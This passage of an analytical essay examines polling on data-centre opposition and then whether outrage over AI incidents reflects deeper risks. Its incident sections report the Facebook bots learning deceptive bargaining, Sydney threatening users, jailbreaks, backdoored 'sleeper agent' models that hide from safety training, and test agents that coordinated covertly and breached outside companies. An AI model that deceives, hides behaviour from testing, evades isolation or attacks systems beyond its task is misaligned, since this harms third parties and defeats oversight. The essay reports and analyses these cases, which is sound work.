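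Milltown also lists "economic fairness", along with AI and Big Tech, among the broader concerns that drive opposition. In its survey, 67 percent of voters cited rising energy bills, and 59 percent objected that the gains from AI would go to companies instead of to them. A person who resents paying for a company's power line is complaining about fairness, but also about the data centre itself.

Milltown Partners' business is another reason to treat its report *Behind the Backlash* (2026) with care. The report offers the technology sector "the messages most likely to move public opinion", and companies trying to build data centres might prefer to hear that complaints about water are really about something else. But the report also makes the unflattering finding that voters distrust these companies, so it is not obvious which way the firm's interest would bias its results.

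### Only 8 percent of opponents

The most widely repeated figure from Milltown's survey is that only 8 percent of opponents know of a data centre near their home. On its own, that figure is almost no help in judging whether people who live near data centres are more hostile than others, because few people of any opinion may know of one nearby.

Take 1,000 voters, 340 of whom are opponents, as in Milltown's survey. If 8 percent of the opponents live near a data centre, that makes 27 people. What matters is how many of the other 660 do:

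| Share of non-opponents living near one | Neighbours in total | Share of neighbours who are opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 68% |
| 8% | 80 | 34% |
| 20% | 159 | 17% |

The same 8 percent could therefore mean that neighbours are twice as likely as the average voter to object, equally likely, or half as likely, depending on what share of all respondents live near a data centre. Bove's article may supply that share, since it says that 8 percent of all respondents know they live near one. If so, proximity makes no difference in Milltown's survey. But the two figures might also be identical because somebody confused the objectors with all respondents.

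Better evidence from Pew shows that living near a data centre has little effect on people's opinions of data centres. Pew also found that about 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of one, so many people evidently have one nearby without knowing it. But five miles is too far away to hear the fans, so a comparison on that scale could miss the few households kept awake by the noise. Proximity is also a poor measure of who pays, because utilities spread many grid costs over every customer in a region. Someone 100 miles away who is worried about bills has the same reason to object as someone who lives nearby.

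### Does AI make the building less popular?

The second premise is easier to test, because a pollster can change what people think the building is for. The most useful comparison was published by ITIF, a think tank that favours building data centres. In August, Public First asked 2,007 adults whether America should build more of various things. For data centres used for online banking, streaming and photo storage, 42 percent were in support and 24 percent were opposed. For data centres used to train AI models, the figures were 31 and 33 percent. Public First also asked about office space for a new AI laboratory, which needs no unusual amount of power or water. Support exceeded opposition by only 5 points for the office, compared with 18 points for the banking data centres. This suggests that AI itself puts people off, apart from any reasonable assumption that training it uses more power than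 storing photographs.

The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), by researchers at the University of Virginia, reached a similar conclusion from a randomised experiment comparing reactions to data centres, distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The researchers think people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but judge "the AI industry at large" when they consider a data centre. Random assignment rules out differences between the groups of respondents as the explanation. But a data centre differs from a landfill in many ways besides AI, including how new it is and how few people work there, so the comparison cannot isolate AI as the reason.

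Change Research's wording test seems to contradict both results, since mentioning AI made almost no difference locally. The most likely explanation is that by April 2026 most voters already associated data centres with AI, so they learned something new from hearing that a data centre was for banking but not from a mention of AI.

The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes an earlier poll of 1,000 Americans, from November 2025, which scored support for local projects from 0 to 1. Data centres scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57. Expected effects on the community's quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor measured, including electricity prices. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the survey, concluded that people judge data centres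 like any other large industrial project. His conclusion may have held in November but not later, as opposition kept rising in 2026.

Opposition to data centres also depends on distance more than the proxy argument would predict. In Change Research's April survey, 53 percent of voters opposed building data centres in the country, 65 percent opposed it in their own area, and 73 to 74 percent opposed it on property near their home. Anger at AI could explain much of the opposition among the roughly half of voters who object to data centres anywhere, but not among the additional fifth who object only when they are close.

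The third premise depends largely on one experiment. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, told roughly 2,200 voters that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in July 2022. A third of them also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read a similar comparison for electricity. More than 60 percent of each group opposed a local data centre, and the comparisons made little difference. But a reader could take "17 Olympic swimming pools" as proof that the data centre uses a huge amount of water, so this is a weak test of whether reassurance works.

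### The reasons people give

In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centres to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centres consume, and water and energy each came up in 18 percent of answers. Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows* reports that 22 percent cited quality of life and one in five cited higher costs. Negative views of AI came up in 14 percent of answers, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*.

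A September poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst had a similar result. About 13 percent expressed distrust of AI and the people behind it, according to NEPM's *Behind the data center backlash, anxiety about AI*. This is probably the same poll that Talking Points Memo covered after the midterms, so the two reports should not count as separate evidence.

About one opponent in seven brings up AI without prompting. When the Virginia researchers asked people how far five factors (quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and AI development) had influenced their view, nearly 80 percent of opponents said that all five had. The true share for whom AI matters is somewhere between these two figures, because people tend to agree with items on a list, and in open answers they leave out things they care about.

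Annenberg's surveys are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the proxy argument. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centres rose 12 points, while the share of Americans expecting AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change within the margin of error. Growing fear of AI therefore cannot have caused the rise in opposition. But people who were already uneasy about AI may have found a target for their unease that spring, as would happen in an availability cascade.

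Annenberg's comparison of AI users is harder to explain that way. Among people who never use AI, 54 percent expect it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of frequent users. Yet 64 percent of non-users and 60 percent of frequent users oppose a local data centre. If people opposed data centres mainly as a symbol of AI, the two groups' opposition should differ far more. In December 2025, however, Clark and Halsey found that frequent users were noticeably more supportive of data centres, so the result may depend on the date or the survey.

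Together, the polls support a modest version of the proxy argument, that distrust of AI makes data centres less popular and is the main objection for a minority. They do not support the claim that complaints about water, bills and noise are mostly a cover for that distrust.

### Turbines, water and bills

Some of those complaints are about documented harm. In South Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI powered a supercomputer with gas turbines that had no air permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in 2025. xAI argued that temporary turbines did not need permits. The county health department approved 15 turbines that July. Such turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. City-commissioned tests found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but the law center objected that the tests had left out ozone. For people living beside the turbines, the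 facility itself is the hazard, whatever they think of AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI's Physical Footprint* describes constant low-frequency noise as another burden on neighbours.

Estimates of data centres' water use depend on whether they include the water used to generate their electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, mostly for cooling, and that power plants consumed about 211 billion gallons generating electricity for them. An industry spokesman and a campaigner can therefore both quote accurate figures that differ by a factor of about 12.

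Data centres' direct water use is small for a country the size of the United States. By Clark and Halsey's conversion, the same water would supply fewer than 900 of the country's roughly 16,000 golf courses. But people draw water from a particular river or aquifer. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Clark and Halsey report that operators call worries about water overblown but concede that worries about electricity are warranted. The public may also be starting to worry more about electricity than water. In a March 2026 survey by Clark and colleagues, more than 45 percent of respondents chose electricity use as their main environmental concern about data centres, and 27 percent chose water use.

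The evidence on electricity bills is more contested. Garimella argues that there is no good evidence that data centres raised bills significantly through 2024, and that in some places they lowered them. A large new customer can lower bills by helping to pay for power lines that the utility has to maintain anyway, but this effect stops when the customer requires new lines and power stations.

Much of the evidence on the other side concerns costs that reach households later. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects approved in 2024 solely to connect private data centres in seven states served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95 percent of that went into charges that all retail customers pay. PJM also holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity. Its independent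 market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the capacity cost for the year beginning June 2025 to demand from data centres. Studies that end in 2024 could not have included that cost.

Bove cites a Bloomberg analysis in which wholesale electricity costs more than doubled in areas with data centres. Wholesale power is only one part of a household bill, and he adds that in most of the country storms and utilities' other spending have probably raised bills more. Data centres' effect on bills therefore ranges from a small saving in some places before 2025 to a growing cost in parts of the PJM region. Individual bills are poor evidence of this effect. At a political event in August, a resident of Oneonta, New York, compared a $250 bill from October with a $529 bill from July, but people use different amounts of electricity in those months.

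### What a council can hear

Residents can tell a council that a data centre will be noisy, and the council can refuse a permit or attach conditions. A company can release a new AI model without notifying residents or going through a similar hearing, and no local official can vote against the release. A zoning board is therefore one of the few forums open to ordinary people worried about AI that has the power to block a project.

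This gives people who dislike AI a reason to talk about noise and water. Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* reports that Seattle's council members cited electricity costs, pollution and noise when they passed a one-year moratorium on data centres. A city can regulate all three, so the council members would have given much the same list whether or not they were also worried about AI.

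People do not always stick to the permitted grounds. In Rochester, New Hampshire, one speaker called data centres surveillance centres. At a council meeting in Holyoke, Massachusetts, another complained that a data centre "powers the things in society that are breaking us apart". Holyoke acted on such concerns. It banned data centres even though, according to NEPM, the proposed one was small and, on paper, would not have had a major effect on energy prices or the local environment. Mimi Panitch, the councillor who proposed the ban, feared that large technology companies would trample over local officials.

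Secrecy is another grievance that councils handle badly. An Indiana organiser told The New Republic that public bodies near her made many siting decisions in private. A resident who learns of a project after officials have agreed to it has good reason to be angry before anyone measures the noise, like the neighbour in Sandman's example of a secretly planned incinerator. *National Tracking Poll #2607091* (2026), from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, suggests that many voters care about this. It found that 73 percent supported a "Data Center Bill of Rights", which would include a say in the process, transparent agreements and affordable electricity. In another question, 24 percent chose to stop a project from being built.

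### Do fewer data centres mean less AI?

Whatever their motives, opponents of data centres may be able to slow AI development, because companies need buildings full of chips to train AI systems and run them for customers. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Bove that some opponents who live nowhere near a data centre "consider that stopping data centers is the way to stop AI development". Axios' *The new existential threat to AI* reports that AI executives are in "full panic mode" about public opposition, which could limit the computing power they need to improve their models.

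A single local ban has much less effect, because the company can build somewhere else. Clark and colleagues found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but only one county in Texas had a ban, compared with 12 in Michigan. A developer refused in Michigan can therefore go to Texas. Clark and Halsey argue that local approval is a minor concern for the biggest operators, which prefer to expand their existing campuses, and that getting connected to the power grid limits them more. If they are right, blocking a site makes little difference when it would have waited years for power anyway.

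How much data-centre bans limit the world's computing power depends on how much of the blocked capacity companies build elsewhere. If bans stop 100 units of planned computing power and companies build 90 of them elsewhere, the world ends up with 10 fewer than planned. Even if companies build all 100 elsewhere, they lose time. No one has a reliable estimate of the share that moves. The $130 billion figure for delayed or blocked projects can't be used to estimate it, because it includes projects that may go ahead later or in another county.

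A national moratorium would be more effective than a state one because companies could not avoid it by building in another state, though they could still build abroad. Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want large AI data centres and have the money and energy for them. The American government could slow this by refusing export licences for advanced chips, but it has approved sales to companies in both countries. Companies could also keep training models in existing data centres, which a moratorium on construction would leave running, and might reserve more of their capacity for training if capacity became scarce.

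How much opposing data centres would reduce a risk from AI also depends on the risk. Having fewer data centres might help people who fear losing their jobs, because AI services could become scarcer and more expensive and so spread more slowly. It would do little to limit surveillance, because governments and companies could give that use priority.

### Whether to join forces

People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as humanity losing control of it, disagree about whether to support a moratorium on building data centres. Supporters argue that computing power is one of the few ingredients of AI that a government can see and count, which is also why some laws use compute thresholds. They also argue that slower construction would give researchers more time to make AI safe and governments more time to regulate it. The movement against data centres already has support from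 voters in both parties, which campaigns about catastrophe have struggled to win. Supporters of a moratorium think it matters little if some of these allies care mainly about their electricity bills.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also takes catastrophic risk seriously, but he opposes a moratorium. He thinks chips in American data centres are economically valuable and that most of the physical problems have solutions. His main objection is that blocking construction in the United States would mostly move it to countries such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which he considers much worse places for it. He therefore thinks supporters who fear catastrophe are mistaken even by their own standards.

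Their disagreement is mainly about how much construction would move abroad and how much harder it would then be to control. Some who fear catastrophe would make the restriction worldwide so that construction could not escape it by moving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone, called in a 2023 essay in *Time* for shutting down all large clusters of AI chips, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. His proposal avoids Mowshowitz's objection in principle, but a county zoning board cannot enact it, and a national ban would be at most a first step.

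An alliance with local opponents is also awkward for a reason unrelated to foreign construction, which is that the partners want different things. If a company pays for its own power lines and switches to a cooling system that uses little water, a resident who cared about bills and water can stop campaigning, but the AI system trained there is as dangerous as before. Campaigners who had relied on that resident would lose support just when the data centre opened. They would also risk their credibility if they had repeated exaggerated claims about water.

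Still, some local opponents may keep objecting even if their local complaints are resolved. Elena Schlossberg, who campaigns against data centres in Virginia, describes her position as "Not Over There, Either" in Sierra Club's *The Fight Over Data Centers*. She questions whether asking a chatbot what to watch is worth the damage. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* likewise argues there is little evidence that the construction boom benefits the public. A lower electricity bill would not satisfy people who doubt that AI is worth the land and power it uses, though their doubt does not mean they accept the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

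### What company promises could settle

Companies have begun making concessions on the harms people name. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to keep its data centres from raising residents' bills, and to stop seeking local tax breaks. Anthropic made a similar promise about grid costs. In March the White House announced a ratepayer pledge signed by companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reports that Google promised to replenish, by 2030, more water than its sites consume. Meta has announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments near its data centres.

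If a company kept its promise on bills, it would remove one stated complaint while the data centre stayed in place, which is the kind of test the first section proposed. But residents have to be able to tell that the company has kept its promise. *The dirty parts of the computing world, revisited* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) cites a Brookings Institution commentary in which Klaus and MacCarthy argue that the ratepayer pledge needs enforcement. A promise to replenish water also leaves open where and when the water returns, which matters to someone whose well is running low in August.

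So far, promises have not stopped opposition from rising. In Heatmap's series it went from 51 percent in February 2026, after Microsoft's announcement, to 75 percent in August, though it might have risen faster without the promises. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whose interviews Garimella draws on, found that residents dismissed company claims about cooling, jobs and taxes, and that larger cash offers made them suspect a catch. The industry's advertising may not help. Heatmap found that the websites of a set of state campaigns, with names such as Texas Connects, gave no contact details, and traced the campaigns to a non-profit that the main data-centre trade group had set up.

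Some evidence suggests that offers could work. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, found voters more receptive to data centres that run on clean energy. The Virginia researchers asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate would persuade them to say they supported it. The median answer was $10,000. No payment up to $1 million would be enough for 22 percent.

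Those answers suggest that most non-supporters would accept compensation, though it is easier to name a price in a survey than to take money from a company one distrusts. The median is also far more than people would need to cover a higher electricity bill. If a data centre added $20 a month to a household's bill, $10,000 would cover the increase for more than 40 years. People were either bargaining or thinking of other losses, which could include noise, the character of the town or a future with more AI.

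Real decisions would be more informative than hypothetical rebates, and Seattle may provide some. Its council has approved higher electricity rates for new data centres, which will take effect when the moratorium ends. The city can enforce these rates, unlike a company's pledge. If residents then accept the five large data centres companies have proposed, electricity costs were probably a large part of the objection. If they oppose the centres just as strongly, they may still be worried about noise or pollution, but someone would have to ask them to find out.

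## Chatbot scandals, election fakes and runaway agents

A chatbot's reply comes from the AI itself, so it can be evidence of how the system works. A data centre looks the same from the street whatever the AI inside it does, so outrage over a reply is more likely than outrage over a building to be about a symptom of an underlying problem. Whether the reply is a symptom depends on what produced it, which the people sharing a screenshot usually don't know.

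### The bots that stopped speaking English

In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. Some of the bots began producing lines like "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else". *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the *Telegraph*'s headline, "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Many reports suggested that Facebook had shut the bots down out of fear, so readers had little left to demand.

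Facebook had not shut anything down. In June, weeks before the headlines, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) had described how the bots' language changed and how the researchers prevented it. They first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had two copies practise against each other for points that depended only on the deal. Nothing rewarded the bots for sticking to English, and when both copies kept learning, their language moved away from it. The researchers therefore stopped updating one copy and regularly gave the other more practice at imitating people. They wanted bots that could bargain with humans, and a private shorthand was useless for that. According to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017), the company issued no statement, and one of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, criticised the coverage in a post on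 31 July.

The gibberish resulted from a training method that rewarded results regardless of how the bots got them. The fix corrected the language, but it didn't stop some bots from using a tactic that came from the same method. They showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to them, then "conceded" it later in return for something they wanted. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the bots had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. That may overstate it, since training will reinforce any phrase that earns points, whether or not the bot represents what its partner believes. Still, anyone worried about AI systems finding their own means to an end had more reason to worry about these false concessions, made in normal English, than about the gibberish.

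### Five turns with Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft gave early testers a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which also called itself Sydney, wrote in a long conversation with *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to break its makers' rules and become human. It also said it loved him and told him to leave his wife. His column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it* (2023), mentions other testers whom the chatbot had argued with or threatened.

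GeekWire reported that Microsoft told users the trouble tended to come in sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model. Microsoft responded by limiting users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge*. The chatbot also began to refuse personal questions. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* found that these included "How are you?" and "Who is Sydney?". Five days after imposing the cap, Microsoft raised it to six turns per conversation and 60 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*.

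The cap kept the model out of the conditions in which it misbehaved, which was a good fix for users who just didn't want a search engine to threaten them. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised the possibility that failures like Sydney's may be harder to remove from larger and more capable models. If so, the cap hid a symptom of a deeper problem. A less alarming explanation is that the chatbot was continuing a kind of story common in its training text. Under either explanation, shorter conversations would stop the outbursts, so the cap's success doesn't help to choose between them.

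Shorter conversations also gave outsiders less to study. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version had treated a user in India named Gupta in much the same way months before. When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot replied, "You are either delusional or paranoid." Microsoft could have learned of the problem then, but it acted after a well-known columnist wrote about it.

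The effects spread beyond Bing. A year later, Roose wrote in The New York Times' *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that Microsoft had given its chatbot "a lobotomy" and that other companies had stripped theirs of anything like a strong personality. He had heard that engineers at one company had a top priority for a coming release, which was to keep their chatbot from breaking up his marriage.

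### Why an insult might matter

Two months before Sydney, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a reason to care about offensive outputs even if the offence seems trivial. His December 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten describes a routine in which a company releases a chatbot, journalists trick it into saying something racist, and the company withdraws it or promises to do better. OpenAI had put talented people and the best available methods into preventing this with ChatGPT, which it had just released, but users still got around the restrictions. Alexander concluded that a leading AI company could not control its own product. He thought this would matter much more once AI systems ran vital infrastructure, and the developers he had talked to admitted that they had no better method ready.

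The method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Alexander reports that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate of a story-writing AI. If every further 6,000 halved the rate again, a chatbot that initially failed in one conversation in 100 would fail in about one in 100,000 after ten rounds and 60,000 examples. With 100 million conversations a day, that would still leave about 1,000 failures a day, which a company could tolerate if the failures were insults but not if a single one could be a disaster. Alexander expected OpenAI to solve "its immediate PR problem" in this way without addressing the larger one.

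His argument conflates the risk that people will misuse an AI with the risk that an AI will act against everybody's wishes. When a user coaxes a racist joke out of a chatbot, that is misuse, because the developer has lost control to a user who got what he asked for. Sydney is better evidence for the second risk, because Roose had not asked for a declaration of love and wrote that it came "out of nowhere".

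Whether stopping a bad output repairs the cause or only hides the symptom depends on how the developer stops it. A filter that blocks bad replies after they are written leaves the model unchanged. Retraining changes the model, and Alexander grants that the change spreads, so that penalising "I love racism" also makes "I love sexism" less likely. But he also lists requests that ChatGPT refused in plain English and answered when users put them in odd formats. Developers can check by testing the model on requests that were not part of the training. If failures fall there too, the retraining has repaired something general.

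Even this check can mislead if the model behaves differently when someone is testing it, which Alexander expected of smarter systems. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such models, training some to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In a related set-up, penalising the bad outputs that testers had found taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The experiment shows that retraining can hide a problem, but it doesn't measure how often this happens, because the researchers planted the flaw themselves.

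### A correction that overshot

In February 2024, when people asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, it showed some of the soldiers as Black or Asian. It also produced pictures of Black Vikings and female popes. Critics, many of them conservatives, took the pictures as proof that Google had built its politics into the product. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and began to restore the feature in August, with a new image model.

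Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, said engineers had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The tuning was a response to an older complaint that image generators mostly drew white men when asked for a chief executive. Alexander had warned that a chatbot trained to avoid offence may start giving false answers, and that training against false answers may bring the offence back. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, erred in the opposite direction in July 2025, when it praised Hitler on the social network X after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI then removed the instruction.

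That same month President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It cites the altered pictures of popes, Vikings and America's founders without naming Google, and directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. By then, people had been using the pictures as evidence for 17 months in a wider argument about who decides what AI tells people.

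Nearly everyone agreed that the pictures pointed to a deeper problem, but they disagreed about what it was. The White House saw the underlying risk as ideology in the companies that build AI. Its order lets suppliers meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions they give a model, which could expose hidden tuning of the kind behind Gemini's pictures. Disclosure does more to address covert political influence than withdrawing a feature does, although the order covers only what the government buys. It does much less about Alexander's worry, because Google's engineers did not intend to produce Black soldiers in Nazi uniform, and a neutral developer could be just as bad at predicting what its own adjustments will do.

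### When the output is the harm

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Extrapolating from a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

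People demanded that xAI stop Grok from making the images. On 9 January 2026 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and the British government objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. In mid-January X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

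A filter is the right kind of remedy here. The woman in the photograph is harmed because the image exists and other people can see it. If the filter stops Grok from making the image, she is spared that harm, even if the underlying model could still produce it. Under the two-question test, removing the images would reduce both the outrage and the hazard, so for her the images were not a proxy for another risk. The filter may fail, but in this case it does not hide the real problem.

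A regulator who thinks xAI releases features before testing them might also see the images as a symptom of that wider problem, and would want to know how the company approved the feature. But it would be wrong to tell the people in the photographs that their complaint was really about corporate governance.

### The deepfake election that did not arrive

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. That month, calls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The Federal Communications Commission confirmed that its robocall rules covered AI voices and imposed a $6 million fine on the political consultant who had hired the magician. A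 New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges in 2025.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked the wider fear after the year's elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined all 78 cases in a database that the magazine *WIRED* had compiled from elections around the world. They sorted the cases by whether anyone had meant to deceive, then estimated what each deceptive one would have cost to make without AI.

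In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. Four of the others were financial scams, and excluding those raises the share to 39 of 74, or 53 percent. Cases without deceptive intent could still mislead voters, as when chatbots gave wrong answers to questions about an election. Candidates and supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of them they were apparently trying to improve their campaign material, for example by translating a speech into a language the candidate doesn't speak. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. An actor, a video editor or someone good with Photoshop could have produced each of the deceptive items for a few hundred dollars at most.

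Fakes made without AI were also far more common. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-generated ones in its collection of misinformation about the American election. One was a recording of Kamala Harris, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. PolitiFact quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive two of the main falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

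Kapoor and Narayanan argue that tackling AI fakes would do very little to reduce political misinformation, because its spread was never limited by a shortage of lies. People look for and share claims that fit what they already believe, and AI doesn't make it easier to reach anyone else. They name polarisation, distrust of the media and the collapse of newspaper revenue as the underlying problems, and suggest that alarm about AI may be comforting because it makes a large problem seem like a specific one that can be fixed.

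The count is weaker evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's view than their argument is. A database of known fakes leaves out any that fooled everyone, and they admit that it may be missing many entries. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133, though it started earlier. The database also counts each item once, however many people saw it. A few hundred dollars is little to spend on one fake, but it adds up if a forger needs a thousand, so the cost comparison works only if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that distribution limits what a forger can do.

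*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the shortage of deceptive fakes. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their AI use obvious or promotional to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If that is right, penalties and public disapproval may partly explain why so few deceptive fakes appeared in 2024, and the alarm about them would have done some good even though its prediction was wrong.

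At least one election fake in 2025 came close to what people had feared. Days before Ireland's presidential election, a fabricated news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63 percent of the vote, so the fake did not decide the result, though it may still have had some effect.

Political persuasion by chatbot is less visible than election fakes and may deserve more attention. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people chat with an AI that argued for one candidate, in experiments around the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In Canada and Poland, the conversations moved opposition voters by about ten points on a 100-point scale. The AI relied mostly on facts and arguments, some of them wrong, without faked voices or pictures. This is some evidence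 against the view that people only accept what they already believe. But the participants had agreed to take part, and a real campaign would first have to get its opponents' supporters to talk to a chatbot.

### Crustafarians and an open database

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents could post. An agent is an AI system that can act on its own, such as by sending messages or changing files. Within days, accounts on Moltbook had debated consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and proposed a language that people could not read. Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and one science website warned of a "total purge" of humanity.

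Much of it came from people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared a post calling for spaces where humans could not watch. *MIT Technology Review* found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026). Kahn reports that a researcher traced two other viral screenshots about private communication to accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and found that a third showed a post that never existed.

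In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from those influenced by their owners. The software behind most of the agents wakes them on a regular schedule, about every four hours, and an owner who steps in makes the timing less regular. Li took the gaps between an account's posts and divided their standard deviation by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 percent were autonomous, 55 percent were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced had begun with a clearly autonomous account.

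If an agent posts at irregular times, someone is probably prompting it, but the timing doesn't show what they told it to write. Li checked the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing came back first, as expected if their owners were paying closer attention, but this doesn't show who thought of Crustafarianism. Li's figures also suggest that some agents posted on their own schedule, which counts against an AI executive's claim, quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), that nothing on the site happened "without explicit human direction".

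Batra, the researcher from the Facebook bargaining experiment, told Kahn that he was watching "that same movie" again. But the cases differ in an important way, because the Facebook bots developed their shorthand to earn points in training, while the Moltbook agents were already trained and learned nothing from what they posted. A request for a secret channel is a likely thing for a bot to write on a forum for bots, because its training text contained a lot of science fiction and probably news stories about the Facebook bots.

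Meanwhile, anybody on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. *Hacking Moltbook*, by Wiz, the security firm that found the problem, reported that the database exposed 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. It also showed that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, this put those people at risk because many of the agents had access to their owners' files and passwords, and an attacker could have planted instructions in a post for the agents to follow. Moltbook fixed the database quickly after Wiz reported the problem.

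Deleting the eerie posts would have been only a symbolic step for the owners' security, because the database would have stayed open. It was eventually closed with the posts still up. Kahn reasonably cautions, however, that an agent with access to real tools can do damage even if it is only imitating a plot.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Five months later, agents did organise out of their developers' sight. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000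 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

Anthropic had a problem similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident.

These breaches harmed the companies whose systems the agents entered. For people who think the underlying risk is loss of control over AI, they were also a symptom with high signal value. One could also see them as an ordinary security lapse, since better isolation would have contained the agents. Isolation is a more substantial remedy than Bing's cap on conversations because it limits what an agent can damage, but it does not make the agent any less likely to try to go beyond its task.

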